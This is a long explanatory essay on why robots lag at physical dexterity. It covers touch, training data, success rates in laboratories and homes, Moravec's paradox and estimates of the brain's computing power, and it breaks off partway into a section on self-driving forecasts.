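While a robot's hand moves through air, a position error of a millimetre rarely matters. Once the hand touches something, the error produces a force of about F = kx, where x is the error and k is the stiffness of the contact. Pushing a millimetre too far into a sponge with a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre adds 0.2 newtons, which is negligible. The same error against a hard plate, at 20,000 newtons per metre, adds 20 newtons, about the weight of two litres of water. A hand moving at 20 centimetres per second covers that millimetre in five milliseconds, much shorter than a person's feedback delay.

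Friction is another difficulty, because a camera can't measure it. Two fingers can hold an object of mass m only if 2μN ≥ mg, where N is the force from each finger, μ is the coefficient of friction and g is the acceleration due to gravity. A dry 300-gram glass with a μ of 0.5 needs about 3 newtons per finger. If the glass is wet and μ falls to 0.2, it needs more than 7 newtons, though it may look the same. A person feels the glass start to slip and squeezes harder within about a tenth of a second.

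Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, blames such effects for simulation's poor record in teaching robots to handle objects. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (2025), he writes that simulation works well for walking and flying, but that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

Soft objects also change shape. Six numbers describe the position and orientation of a wooden block, but a towel modeled as a grid of 20 by 20 points requires 1,200, and every tug changes many of them. The robot's hand also often hides the object just when its exact position matters most.

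People get around these problems largely by touch. The roboticist Rodney Brooks writes in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that the hairless skin of the hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, roughly 1,000 of them at each fingertip. One kind detects the tiny vibrations an object makes as it begins to slip.

Brooks describes two films from a Swedish laboratory. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, and she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long. She still lights it, using her eyes, the feeling left in the rest of her hand and a lifetime of practice. The films are good evidence that fingertip touch makes fine work faster, but not that such work is impossible without it.

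Most robot hands are far simpler. The standard design is still the one from the mid-1960s, with two parallel fingers that open and close. Brooks writes that nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial use. Warehouses often use suction cups, and shippers have adopted soft packages partly because suction cups grip them well.

### From demonstrations to movements

The leading approach to teaching robots is to train a vision-language-action model, a network that takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco start-up, makes a series of these models called π. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics models follow the same general approach.

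Developers usually begin with teleoperation, in which a person moves a copy of the robot's arm, or wears a headset and holds controllers, and the robot follows. The computer records the camera images and the position of every joint. *LA4VLA* (2026) collected 100 demonstrations of each of three tasks, such as pushing a book into a shelf, using one arm with a two-finger gripper. One camera was on the wrist and another filmed from the side.

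Training on these recordings usually starts from a vision-language model that has already learned from text and pictures, so the robot doesn't need demonstrations to learn what a cup looks like. In *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel how such a model controls a robot. When instructed to clean a kitchen, the model may first generate a smaller instruction, such as to pick up the sponge. A second network, the "action expert", then turns the current step and the images into continuous movement.

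Like a driving planner, the action expert can't just average its demonstrations, or it might reach between a mug's handle and its rim. Physical Intelligence uses a method called flow matching to avoid this. In training, the software mixes a recorded series of movements, a, with random noise, ε:

x = (1 − s)ε + sa

Here s runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the recorded movement). The network takes x, s and the robot's situation as input and learns to predict a − ε, the direction from the noise to the movement. To generate a new movement, the software starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted direction in small steps until s reaches 1. Different starting points can lead to the handle or the rim, but rarely to the gap between them.

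The network produces a short series of movements in each pass. In the *LA4VLA* example, each series has 25 steps. If an arm took an assumed 25 steps a second and finished each series before checking its cameras again, it could take a full second to react to a slip. Developers can shorten the series, but each new one needs another pass through a large network. In 2025, Patel put the time for one pass at about 100 milliseconds, long enough for an object that slips free to fall five centimetres.

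### Success rates in the laboratory

Robots now succeed at some household tasks almost every time in places where researchers have trained them. They succeed far less often when a task needs a precise fit or something changes partway through. The table gives results from four papers published between July and November 2026: *RxBrain*, *Beyond Which*, *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* and *HEIR*.

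| Source | Task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| *RxBrain* | Set a table | 97% |
| *RxBrain* | Fold a pair of glasses and put them away | 95% |
| *RxBrain* | Pick up rubbish | 68% |
| *Beyond Which* | Handle the right block among several | 90% |
| *Beyond Which* | Insert one object into another | 55% |
| *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* | Two static tasks (baseline model) | 61% |
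| *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* | Two dynamic tasks (baseline model) | 29% |
| *HEIR* | 20 pick-and-place tasks in natural household scenes | 68% |

The rows come from different robots and laboratories, so only comparisons within a paper mean much. *RxBrain* has the most precise estimates because it ran 100 trials per task. *HEIR* ran three trials per task, and its best model succeeded in 41 of 60, which is compatible with a true success rate of about 56% to 79%.

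The *HEIR* researchers also tried openly available models without extra training, and these mostly failed in the same scenes. Even the models in the table needed data from the setting before they worked there. But general training does help with unfamiliar objects. In *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026), a pretrained model scored 82.5% on multi-step tasks with objects that were not in its training data, while a comparison model without that pretraining scored 47.5%. Both scores include partial credit for unfinished tasks.

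### Unfamiliar homes

Figure's test was harder in one respect, because it took place in homes where the company had never collected data. Figure rented 30 of these homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, and its Helix 2.5 model controlled the robots. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) sets out the rules. To tidy a living room, the robot had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, taking at most a minute per toy. It had up to three minutes to fold each towel, with the corners within an inch of each other. To make a bed, it had to pull up the pillows and both corners of the duvet and leave the cover smooth. A half-finished chore counted as a failure, as did any attempt in which a person stepped in for safety.

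The robots completed 237 of 420 attempts, according to Alexander Леви in *«Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении»*. 华尔街见闻's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* reports that Figure had already trained the robots on all three chores in other places, so the test measured whether they could repeat them with new furniture and objects.

Small error rates on individual steps can add up to frequent failures on a whole chore. If the robot tidied 56% of living rooms and its chances with each of 14 toys were independent, it would have collected each toy about 96% of the time. To finish 99% of rooms, it would have to collect 99.93% of toys, cutting its errors per toy almost sixtyfold.

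The robots are also slow at some tasks. In Figure's videos, a robot tidied a living room in about a minute and a half but took more than five minutes to fold four towels, according to 凤凰网's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). That is over 75 seconds per towel, compared with perhaps ten for a person. While tidying, the robot missed its last object, then changed its angle and succeeded on the next try.

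Physical Intelligence tested its π0.7 model on a pair of industrial arms for which the company had no folding data. The model folded T-shirts in 80% of attempts. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that experienced teleoperators did about as well on their first try with those arms. The operators would probably improve with practice, but the result suggests that, for folding shirts, the software uses the arms nearly as well as a person new to them.

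The same model did much worse at loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. It succeeded 5% of the time on its own and 95% with step-by-step guidance from a person, according to Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026). It also couldn't make toast from a single command. So the robot could perform the individual movements but struggled to put them in order. The Decoder reports that the training data included another robot opening an air fryer and putting a bottle inside, which makes the guided success less novel than it appears.

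Stanford's BEHAVIOR Challenge compares robot-control systems on the same long chores in simulated houses. The robot has to search several rooms, handle many objects and work for minutes without help. The challenge supplied more than 1,200 hours of teleoperated demonstrations for its 50 chores, or about 24 hours per chore. The 2025 winner, an independent team called the Robot Learning Collective, completed 12.4% of attempts. A team from NVIDIA came second with 11.4%.

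The winners scored 0.26 on the ranking measure, which gives credit for each part of a chore, so their robot often made some progress before failing. It nearly mastered some chores and failed others in all ten trials. These results are a year old, and models have improved since. But a person with 24 hours of practice at one household chore would rarely fail it, so the gap in data efficiency between people and machines looks even wider for chores than for driving.

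### Robots in paid work

The industry federation counted five million industrial robots in 2025, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. Most of them repeat the same movements on parts that arrive in the same place, so they avoid most of the difficulties a robot would face in a kitchen.

In a ten-month trial in 2025, Figure's previous humanoid robot placed more than 90,000 metal parts for welding at a BMW plant in South Carolina. It ran for about 1,250 hours, placing a part about every 50 seconds. BMW added safety barriers and partitions. The trial is good evidence of the robot's endurance but weak evidence of its dexterity, because the task hardly varied.

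Parcel sorting involves more variety. Goldberg co-founded Ambi Robotics, whose machines have sorted more than 100 million packages and collected 22 years of robot data. That is about 520 packages an hour per machine. He writes that each machine drops a package "a few times an hour" and a person helps. If "a few" means three, that is about one package in 170.

Home robots have barely reached customers. The company 1X has been taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid, and is due to start American deliveries in 2026. Owners can book a remote expert to supervise chores that NEO cannot yet do alone. As with Tesla's remotely driven robotaxis, a chore finished this way is weak evidence of the machine's own skill.

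### Learning dexterity from video

Brooks, who has built robots for decades and now runs a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots, thinks humanoid makers are collecting the wrong data. In *Project Go-Big*, Figure set out to train robots on videos of people at home. The first result was a robot that learned to walk where it was told without any robot demonstrations. However, video doesn't record how hard people grip a cup, and a robot needs almost none of that information to walk to a table.

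More broadly, Brooks argues that earlier successes in machine learning built on long experience of recording sounds and pictures for people. Speech recognition started from sound that engineers had already split into frequency bands, and image recognition started from networks whose structure imitated part of the visual system. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch and play it back, so Brooks sees no good starting point for learning dexterity.

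This argument doesn't fully support his conclusion. Newer image networks called vision transformers dropped much of that built-in structure and learned from more data instead. A well-designed way of representing touch might therefore save a lot of training without being essential. His claim that video lacks necessary information is stronger, because more video doesn't supply forces that no camera recorded.

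Helix 2.5 partly tests that claim. Figure trained two versions of the model on identical data for the three chores, but first trained one on Index, its collection of human behaviour. That version succeeded in 56% of attempts and the other in 9%. So video of people can teach a robot something useful about handling objects in new places, contrary to the idea that it is simply the wrong data.

But the chores hardly test fine touch. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who estimated in 2025 that robots trained from demonstrations were precise to about one to three centimetres and noted that this is enough for folding towels. Figure's one-inch tolerance for towel corners falls inside that range. Toys and pillows also survive a clumsy grip. The 55% success rate for insertion in *Beyond Which* fits Brooks's view better, although insertion also depends on precise vision. His view would be seriously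 weakened if a robot without touch sensors could button unfamiliar shirts or light matches about as well as people do.

Figure no longer relies on vision alone. Its *Introducing Helix 02* describes cameras in the robot's palms and touch sensors in its fingertips, which feed the network that controls the whole body. Brooks can count this as a concession that robots need touch, but it also weakens his forecast, because he was writing about companies he believed were ignoring touch. University groups are also collecting richer data. MIT researchers attached a robot hand to a glove so that the wearer's fingers move the robot's fingers and feel some of the force on its joints.

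Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg of Physical Intelligence take the opposite view from Brooks, arguing in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task* that a lack of intelligence has held robots back more than their hardware has. Teleoperation can test this one task at a time. If a practised person can do a task through the robot's cameras and grippers, the hardware is good enough and the software has to improve. If the person can't, the robot won't learn the task by imitation either, and it needs better hands, more senses or a technique that no person has demonstrated. People can fold shirts this way. A more revealing test would be one of Holson's proposed challenges, hanging up a dress shirt that starts with one sleeve inside out and at least one button done up.

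### The 100,000-year data gap

Goldberg objects that robots have too little training data. He estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the data used to train a large vision-language model. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens (pieces of words) has processed about 11 trillion words, which would take a person about 86,000 years to read nonstop at 250 words a minute. When Goldberg wrote in August 2025, the largest reported set of teleoperated robot data amounted to about one year.

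At that rate, he calculates, a general-purpose robot would take another 100,000 years. He expects the rate to change, and it has. In November 2025 the start-up Generalist announced a model trained on 270,000 hours of real-world handling data, or about 31 years. If collection started at one year of data per year, the total would pass 100,000 years in the seventeenth year with annual doubling, or in the sixth with tenfold annual growth.

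Video is growing much faster than robot data. By September 2026, people were adding about 35 minutes of footage to Figure's Index every second, Леви reports. A year at that rate would add 2,100 years of video, and Index would reach Goldberg's total in about 48 years, or sooner if the rate rises. Figure's *Introducing Index* says that every 1,000 hours contains 373 different tasks and 116 places.

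Goldberg would not count most of this footage, because robot training needs the commands that produced each movement as well as the pictures. He thinks recovering exact finger movements from ordinary video is extremely difficult. Figure's jump from 9% to 56% shows that a robot can benefit from human video without closing the gap he described, but it doesn't show how much more footage would be needed to reach 99%.

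Hours of experience are also a poor measure of what a robot can learn. The world's five million industrial robots, working around the clock, would produce 100,000 years of recordings in about a week, but nearly all of it would show the same welds and boxes. No one knows whether robots need as much data as language models. A 16-year-old can wash dishes, tie shoelaces and change a light bulb after only about nine years of waking experience.

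Levine told Patel that the useful question is how much data robots need to start doing paid work, because that work then produces more data, a cycle he called a flywheel. His median estimate for robots that can run a household was five years, or about 2030. Goldberg said in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025) that robot surgeons and butlers would not arrive even within ten years.

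Goldberg and Levine disagree less about the method than about how quickly it will work. Both want working robots to collect the data, and Goldberg cites Waymo and Ambi as examples. He would first get the robots working with conventional engineering, such as explicit geometry and tested control rules, and let learning take over gradually. Levine expects general models to be useful much sooner than Goldberg does. Both men have companies built around their approaches.

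Later evidence supports part of Levine's case. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence opened its models to businesses, which can upload their own data, adapt a model and run it on their robots (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026). The release came within the one to two years in which Levine had hoped to see robots doing useful work. But the flywheel also requires robots to improve from that work, and Levine acknowledges in the summary of his 2026 talk, *Robotic Learning with Autonomous Data*, that most robot learning still depends mainly on human demonstrations. Ambi's data come from a narrow task, and there is little public evidence so far that sorting packages teaches a robot to load a dishwasher.

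### Cheap mistakes and endless tasks

Levine gives a good reason why household robots might become useful with less skill than a driverless car needs. Parents would let a child try washing the dishes unsupervised, but would never let the child drive alone. A robot that folds a shirt badly can unfold it, try again and learn from the mistake. It can also usually stop and wait for remote help, which a car at 65 mph can't do.

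The success rate a robot needs depends on how long its failures take to fix. Suppose a robot completes a chore with probability p, saving its owner T minutes. A failure takes C minutes to fix, and checking the work takes S minutes either way. The robot saves time if pT > (1 − p)C + S. If T is 5, C is 2 and S is 1, it needs to succeed only 43% of the time, so a robot with a 56% success rate would already save time. If a failure breaks something that takes an hour to replace, the required rate rises to 94%.

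Some household errors are far more serious than that. A robot might leave a pan on a lit stove or fall on a toddler. Brooks considers two-legged humanoids unsafe to stand near while they walk, which is one reason to put early home robots on wheels. A wheeled base can just stop, while a walking robot that loses power may fall over.

The variety of housework also makes it hard to automate. Driving is one job with a few controls, and Waymo could train on 447,000 hours of people doing it. Housework includes thousands of jobs, most of which nobody has recorded in comparable detail, and each home is arranged differently. Companies can avoid much of this variety by selling robots for one task in one kind of building, as Ambi does. Those robots may spread well before any machine can take over a whole household, because the acceptable error rate depends on what the robot is handling. A warehouse can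 tolerate one dropped package in 170, but at that rate a home robot that handled 50 plates and glasses a day would drop one about every three days.

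## Moravec's paradox and dating physical skill by computing power

Robots' trouble with housework fits a pattern that the roboticist Hans Moravec described almost forty years ago. In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) wrote that computers could fairly easily be made to match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that getting them to see and move around as well as a one-year-old was very hard and perhaps impossible. This observation became known as Moravec's paradox. Moravec still expected machines to equal people within forty years, in perceiving and acting as well as in reasoning, and he later tried to estimate the date from the falling price of computing.

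### Why chess came before picking up the pieces

In *The Universal Robot* (1991), Moravec recalled that researchers at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to their computers in the early 1970s. Programs that only reasoned did about as well as first-year college students, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed. By 1991 his university, Carnegie Mellon, had built two desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level, as long as someone typed in the moves. A machine that could find and move ordinary chess pieces was still complex and unreliable.

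Moravec attributed the difference to evolution. For hundreds of millions of years, animals that saw and moved badly tended to die, so natural selection organised large parts of the brain to do those tasks efficiently. Abstract reasoning may be less than 100,000 years old, and the brain isn't well organised for it. People overlook how hard seeing and moving are because everyone can do them. They think reasoning is harder than it is because they are bad at it and, before computers, had nothing better to compare themselves with.

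If he was right, a machine needs far more computing power to pick up a chess piece than to choose where it should go.

### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. About a million nerve fibres carry its output, and each one signals edges or movement in its own patch of the image about ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions to produce one such signal. Matching the retina therefore takes

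1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions per second.

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, and scaling up the retina's figure by that ratio gives 10^14 (100 trillion) instructions per second for the whole brain. Moravec's 1988 figure for the brain was a tenth of that, although he used the same figure for the retina. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), Moravec called the step from retina to brain "a risky extrapolation".

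Moravec found some support for his estimate of the brain's computing power in chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, performed the equivalent of about 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, or a thirtieth of that estimate. The two figures agree if Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. Moravec thought this plausible, but he had no independent evidence for the fraction, so the match is only weak support for his estimate.

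Moravec expected humanlike robots to make economic sense once a computer as powerful as a brain cost about $1,000, which he predicted would happen in the 2020s. In 1998 a typical robotics program ran on about 500 million instructions per second. Matching the brain would take 200,000 times more, or between 17 and 18 doublings. Computing power had doubled every two years after the Second World War and every year by the late 1990s. The slower rate gives a date of about 2033, and the faster one about 2016.

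Moravec expected robots to become more skilled as computers got faster because he thought AI had always kept pace with its hardware. From 1960 to 1990, most AI researchers used computers that ran about a million instructions per second, enough for a robot to track a white line. When researchers got computers 100 times faster, experimental vehicles began following roads.

The economist Robin Hanson objected in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998) that Moravec's examples, such as chess and speech recognition, were subjects that many researchers had avoided because they needed so much computing. Those researchers worked on problems where they thought programs lacked knowledge, which faster computers might not help with. Hanson also asked whether Moravec would fire most AI researchers and give the rest supercomputers. Moravec calculated that ten researchers funded this way would have enough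 computing after 14 years, while a thousand ordinary ones would have to wait 20. But he doubted that ten people could get through enough trial and error, which concedes that computing power isn't the only limit.

### Later estimates of the brain's computing power

In the same commentary, Anders Sandberg noted that the retina is unusual tissue, flat and highly specialised. He also objected to scaling by size. By his count, the brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, which would cut Moravec's estimate to between 10^12 and 10^13. (Sandberg wrote that it would raise the estimate, apparently by mistake.) He also estimated that 10^16 signals per second pass between small groups of neurons in the cortex.

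Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, estimated the computing power needed to match the human brain. He consulted more than 30 experts for the funder Open Philanthropy and relied mainly on a count of signals between neurons. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons, and he assumed that each neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second. That gives 10^13 to 10^15 signals through synapses per second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 arithmetic operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, it needs 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second in total. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough.

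Carlsmith also re-examined the retina, which does more than Moravec assumed, such as anticipating motion and adjusting to changes in light. Neural networks that predict the retina's output suggest that it needs 10^13 to 10^14 operations per second, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Scaling that up to the whole brain gives 10^16 to 10^20. Carlsmith gave this range little weight, partly because those networks may use far more computing than the task requires.

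Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, made a simpler calculation in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024). Erdil multiplied 10^14 synapses by 1 to 100 firings per second to get 10^14 to 10^16.

### The chips now in robots and cars

Computers built for robots have now reached this range. *Introducing NVIDIA Jetson Thor, the Ultimate Platform for Physical AI* (Maheshwari, 2025) gives the specifications of two Jetson Thor modules, the T5000 and the smaller T4000. NVIDIA says 1X and Boston Dynamics are among the companies building on Jetson Thor. It also says its car computer, DRIVE AGX Thor, performs up to 10^15 operations per second. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Solutions* describes a robotaxi design that uses two of these car computers.

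| Estimate or computer | Basis | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | Retina scaled up to the brain | 10^13 |
| Moravec, 1998 | Retina scaled up to the brain | 10^14 |
| Sandberg, 1998 | Signals between groups of neurons | 10^16 |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | Mainly signals through synapses | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Erdil, 2024 | Signals through synapses | 10^14 to 10^16 |
| Jetson T4000 (robots) | 8-bit arithmetic | 3 × 10^14 |
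| Jetson T5000 (robots) | 8-bit arithmetic | 5 × 10^14 |
| DRIVE AGX Thor (cars) | 8-bit arithmetic | Up to 10^15 |

The T4000 costs $1,999 and the T5000 $2,999, according to TechRepublic's *Nvidia's Jetson AGX Thor 'Robot Brain' Is Now Available*. Prices in general have roughly doubled since Moravec made his forecast in 1998, so the T4000 costs about $1,000 in 1998 dollars, and it is three times as fast as his estimate for the brain. By that measure, his hardware forecast was right. The chips' operations are simpler than the general-purpose instructions he counted, but they are the kind neural networks mostly use.

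Moravec's estimate of the brain's memory, however, was 100 terabytes, allowing one byte per synapse. The T5000 has 128 gigabytes, nearly 800 times less. It can read only 273 gigabytes per second, so a network that filled its memory and used every number in it could run only about twice a second. To run ten times a second, such a network would have to fit in about 27 gigabytes. A robot that has to react to a slipping glass therefore needs either a network much smaller than its memory or software that reads only a small part of the network for each decision.

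### What follows if the hardware is here and the skill isn't

Moravec also predicted what robots would do at each level of computing power. In 2000 he expected "universal robots" with the computing power of a lizard, 5 × 10^9 instructions per second, perhaps by 2010. People would be able to program them for almost any simple chore. In 1991 he had imagined this first generation cleaning bathrooms and cooking gourmet meals from fresh ingredients. The T5000 is about 100,000 times as fast as the computers he expected in those robots, yet Figure's robots failed 44% of their attempts at three simple chores in unfamiliar homes.

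The prediction still fails with a higher estimate for the brain. If the brain needs 10^17 operations per second, the top of Carlsmith's main range, then all of Moravec's figures would be 1,000 times too low. His lizard-like robot would need 5 × 10^12 operations per second, and the T5000 would still be about 100 times faster.

Laboratories could afford the necessary hardware before it became cheap. This weakens a possible defense of Moravec, that software needs a few years to catch up now that prices have fallen. Carlsmith noted in 2020 that a chip costing about $10,000 already performed up to 10^14 operations per second. That price is too high for a household robot but not for a laboratory, and a laboratory robot doesn't have to carry its computer. Around 1970, Stanford's robot cart and a robot called Shakey were already linked by radio to large mainframes.

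A shortage of computing power is therefore unlikely to explain most of the lag in handling objects. More likely explanations are shortcomings in training data, learning methods, and robot hands' sense of touch. Carlsmith separates the computing needed to run a skilled system from the computing and data needed to train it, and a robot can have plenty of computing power to run a skill without having what it needs to learn one. This is close to Hanson's objection. Moravec accepted that unconscious skill needs a great deal of stored knowledge, and he hoped that a commercial robot industry would gather it. Levine's flywheel also depends on such an industry gathering that knowledge.

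A machine also doesn't need as much computing power as a brain to match people at one physical skill. The racing drone Swift beat champion pilots using a computer small enough for it to carry. Carlsmith compares his method of estimating the brain's computing power to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows that this many bricks are enough but not that fewer would fail. Such estimates can therefore give us reason to doubt that hardware is holding robots back, but we can't use them to work out when robots will gain a particular skill.

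### Ten bits per second

One can also measure a task by how much information a person's actions contain per second. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate about 10 bits per second for a wide range of human behaviour. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. A fast typist, for example, types about ten characters a second. Each character carries only about one bit because English is so predictable, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second.

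Hand movements give similar rates. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* describes how the psychologist Paul Fitts measured the difficulty of reaching for a target in bits. In his formula, reaching a distance D for a target of width W has a difficulty of log2(2D/W) bits. Moving a hand 32 centimetres to a target 2 centimetres wide is 5 bits, and doing it in half a second is again 10 bits per second.

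The senses take in far more information. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* explains that Zheng and Meister's figure for one eye, 1.6 billion bits per second, comes from 6 million light-sensitive cells each producing about 270 bits per second. It also notes that their claim about how slowly people work is disputed.

Taken alone, the figure of 10 bits per second understates how hard physical skill is to automate, because it counts only differences that change the outcome. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, pressing the same key slightly harder adds nothing to the count, because the text stays the same. A robot still has to control how hard it presses. It also has to work out which few bits matter among more than a billion arriving each second. A driver approaching a parked van may make only one decision, to slow down, but first has to notice the feet underneath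 it.

Zheng and Meister's figure also can't explain Moravec's paradox, since typing, remembering and moving all have about the same rate. It may do more to explain why machines need so much practice. If people's choices carry 10 bits per second, fifty hours of a learner's driving contain less than a quarter of a megabyte of decisions. Recordings of human actions would then provide little instruction, however detailed the accompanying video.

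### Erdil's evolutionary argument

Erdil tried to strengthen Moravec's evolutionary explanation, beginning with the genome, the complete set of a person's DNA. Its 3 billion base pairs hold at most two bits each, or 750 megabytes in total, though Erdil estimates 400 megabytes. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses stores one byte, the brain holds 100 terabytes, more than 100,000 times as much as the genome. The genome is therefore too small to list the brain's connections. Moravec had made the same observation in 1998 and contrasted people with insects, whose genomes are large enough to specify their wiring.

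Erdil concludes that evolution mostly shaped how the brain is laid out and how it learns, and added some basic instincts, so everything else has to come from experience. A person lives about a billion seconds by the age of 30, so by his figures a brain performs 10^23 to 10^25 operations while it learns. Leading AI systems use at least as many operations and train on much more data. Erdil reasons that the brain must therefore have better learning methods for the things people still do better.

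He expects its advantage to be greatest for skills that are old and that strongly affected how many descendants an animal left. Seeing and moving meet both conditions. Abstract reasoning is valuable but too new. Communication is old, but an animal gains little from communicating well if the rest of its species can't, so selection did little to improve it until human culture began to develop rapidly.

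Strong selection on a trait also leaves people much alike in it. Nobody's metabolism is ten times as efficient as someone else's, but one mathematician may well be ten times as productive as another. Erdil thinks people judge a task's difficulty by how much people differ at it, and so rank chess as harder than language and language as harder than muscle control, when the true order is the reverse. The forecasting rule he draws from this is that the further the best people are ahead of the median person after equal training, the sooner AI should be able to do the task.

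The genome argument does not rule out inherited motor skill. The largest driving model in Waymo's scaling study had 118 million parameters. At one byte per parameter, six copies would fit in the genome's 750 megabytes. That model did no vision of its own, and much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain, but DNA could still hold a compact controller for movement as well as a method of learning. Foals walk within hours of birth, which leaves little time for practice. If animals inherit part of the skill, machines have to learn that part from data.

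Part of Erdil's case is also circular. Long selection produces a better design only if there was room for improvement, and his main evidence of such room is AI's poor performance at some evolutionarily old skills. He admits this isn't decisive.

His rule about differences between people fits the evidence from sport better. People differ enormously in their skill at table tennis and drone racing, and machines beat professionals at both before they could reliably tidy an unfamiliar living room. But sports also have clear scores and are easy to simulate, which may explain the machines' earlier success instead.

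### Which jobs should resist automation

From this argument Erdil predicted which work AI would take over first:

- the abstract parts of mathematics and science, including AI research
- software engineering
- writing novels, composing music and making digital art
- substantial parts of senior management, though he expected AI to help managers more than replace them

Erdil expected the jobs of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to be automated later because they take dexterity. Teachers and pharmacists usually work in person too, but he thinks this won't protect them as long because their jobs make few demands on perception or movement.

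Since Erdil wrote this in December 2024, AI has advanced much faster in mathematics and programming than in housework, as he expected. Driving fits his theory less well, because it depends heavily on perception and movement, yet Waymo already runs a taxi service without drivers. The theory can allow for this because he also expects automation to come sooner where AI can train on far more data than a person sees in a lifetime. But it makes firm predictions only when the kind of skill and the amount of training data suggest the same timing. Both suggest late automation for plumbing, because it is a physical skill that few people have recorded.

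### Objections to the paradox

*Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, argues that nobody has tested the paradox. A proper test would compare how hard each task in a broad sample is for people and for AI. Many tasks are easy for both, such as playing tic-tac-toe or measuring how bright an image is, and others are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs or reading undeciphered scripts. Researchers find neither kind interesting, so they mostly discuss tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other.

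This effect can be strong. Suppose there are 400 tasks, with 100 in each combination of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for AI, so that the two kinds of difficulty are unrelated. If researchers ignore 90% of the tasks that are easy for both or hard for both, 220 tasks remain, and 200 of those (91%) fit the paradox.

This is a good objection to the slogan that whatever is hard for people is easy for AI, but a weaker one to Moravec's narrower claim about perception and movement. Engineers have worked on robot hands for decades, yet judging by the results, most adults can still handle a wet glass better than any robot. Sampling more tasks would not change that. Erdil also rejects the slogan. He thinks brains and neural networks work in basically similar ways, and that selection obscures a link between which tasks are hard for each.

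Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation. The reasoning programs that Moravec praised worked only on closed problems with fixed rules, such as arranging blocks. Reasoning about open-ended problems takes common sense, which is hard for machines according to the paradox. So reasoning may not be a separate, recent skill that a machine can learn without the older skills it builds on.

Language models partly support this, since they became useful reasoners only after learning a great deal of everyday knowledge. But they learned it mostly from text, without a body, and models that reason well still have trouble following tangled lines. So reasoning seems to need common sense, but not the ability to see and move as people do. Narayanan's claim that AI still can't replace expert reasoning in scientific research quickly became outdated in mathematics, where AI systems now produce original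 results.

Narayanan suggests that feedback matters more than evolution in determining which skills AI masters first. A chess program can play millions of games and learn at once who won, but nobody can score millions of legal arguments that way. This explains some things that Moravec's account doesn't, such as why robots mastered table tennis before tidying. It also explains the progress in mathematics and programming, where computers can check many answers. Erdil's account explains that progress too, so it isn't evidence for one account over the other.

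Better tests would be old skills that are easy to score, such as running, and new ones that are hard to score, such as senior management. A robot has already beaten the human half-marathon record, though largely for mechanical reasons. If AI takes over most of a chief executive's decisions before robots can run and climb over rough ground as well as people do, that would favour Erdil's view.

Narayanan finally warns that the paradox gives people false comfort about robots. People used to cite computer vision as an example of it, until neural networks brought a sudden leap around 2012. Most of the ideas behind that leap dated from the 1980s, but chips had been too slow to make them work. The episode is a reason not to assume that any physical skill is far off for machines, but it also supports Moravec's view that hardware holds AI back. Robots already have fast chips, so a similar leap in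 handling objects would probably need a different cause, such as a cheap way to record touch.

In 1998 Moravec compared advances in computing to a flood rising over a landscape of human abilities. Arithmetic was in the lowlands, already underwater, chess was in the foothills, and hand-eye coordination was among the highest peaks. He expected the water to cover even the peaks within half a century, or by about 2048.

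## Self-driving forecasts and what they say about AI timelines

Moravec's forecast for physical skill can't be checked until about 2048, but dozens of forecasts about self-driving cars have already reached their target dates. Company leaders predicted badly, and some independent researchers came much closer. People draw very different conclusions about AI timelines from this record, partly because they disagree about why the cars were late.

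### Promises by company leaders

Elon Musk's predictions of when cars will drive themselves are the best known. Electrek lists at least one for every year from 2015 to 2019, and he has kept making them since.

| Date of promise | Promise | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | "Complete autonomy" in about two years | First passengers without an employee on board in January 2026 |
| October 2016 | A drive from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 with nobody touching the controls | Missed |
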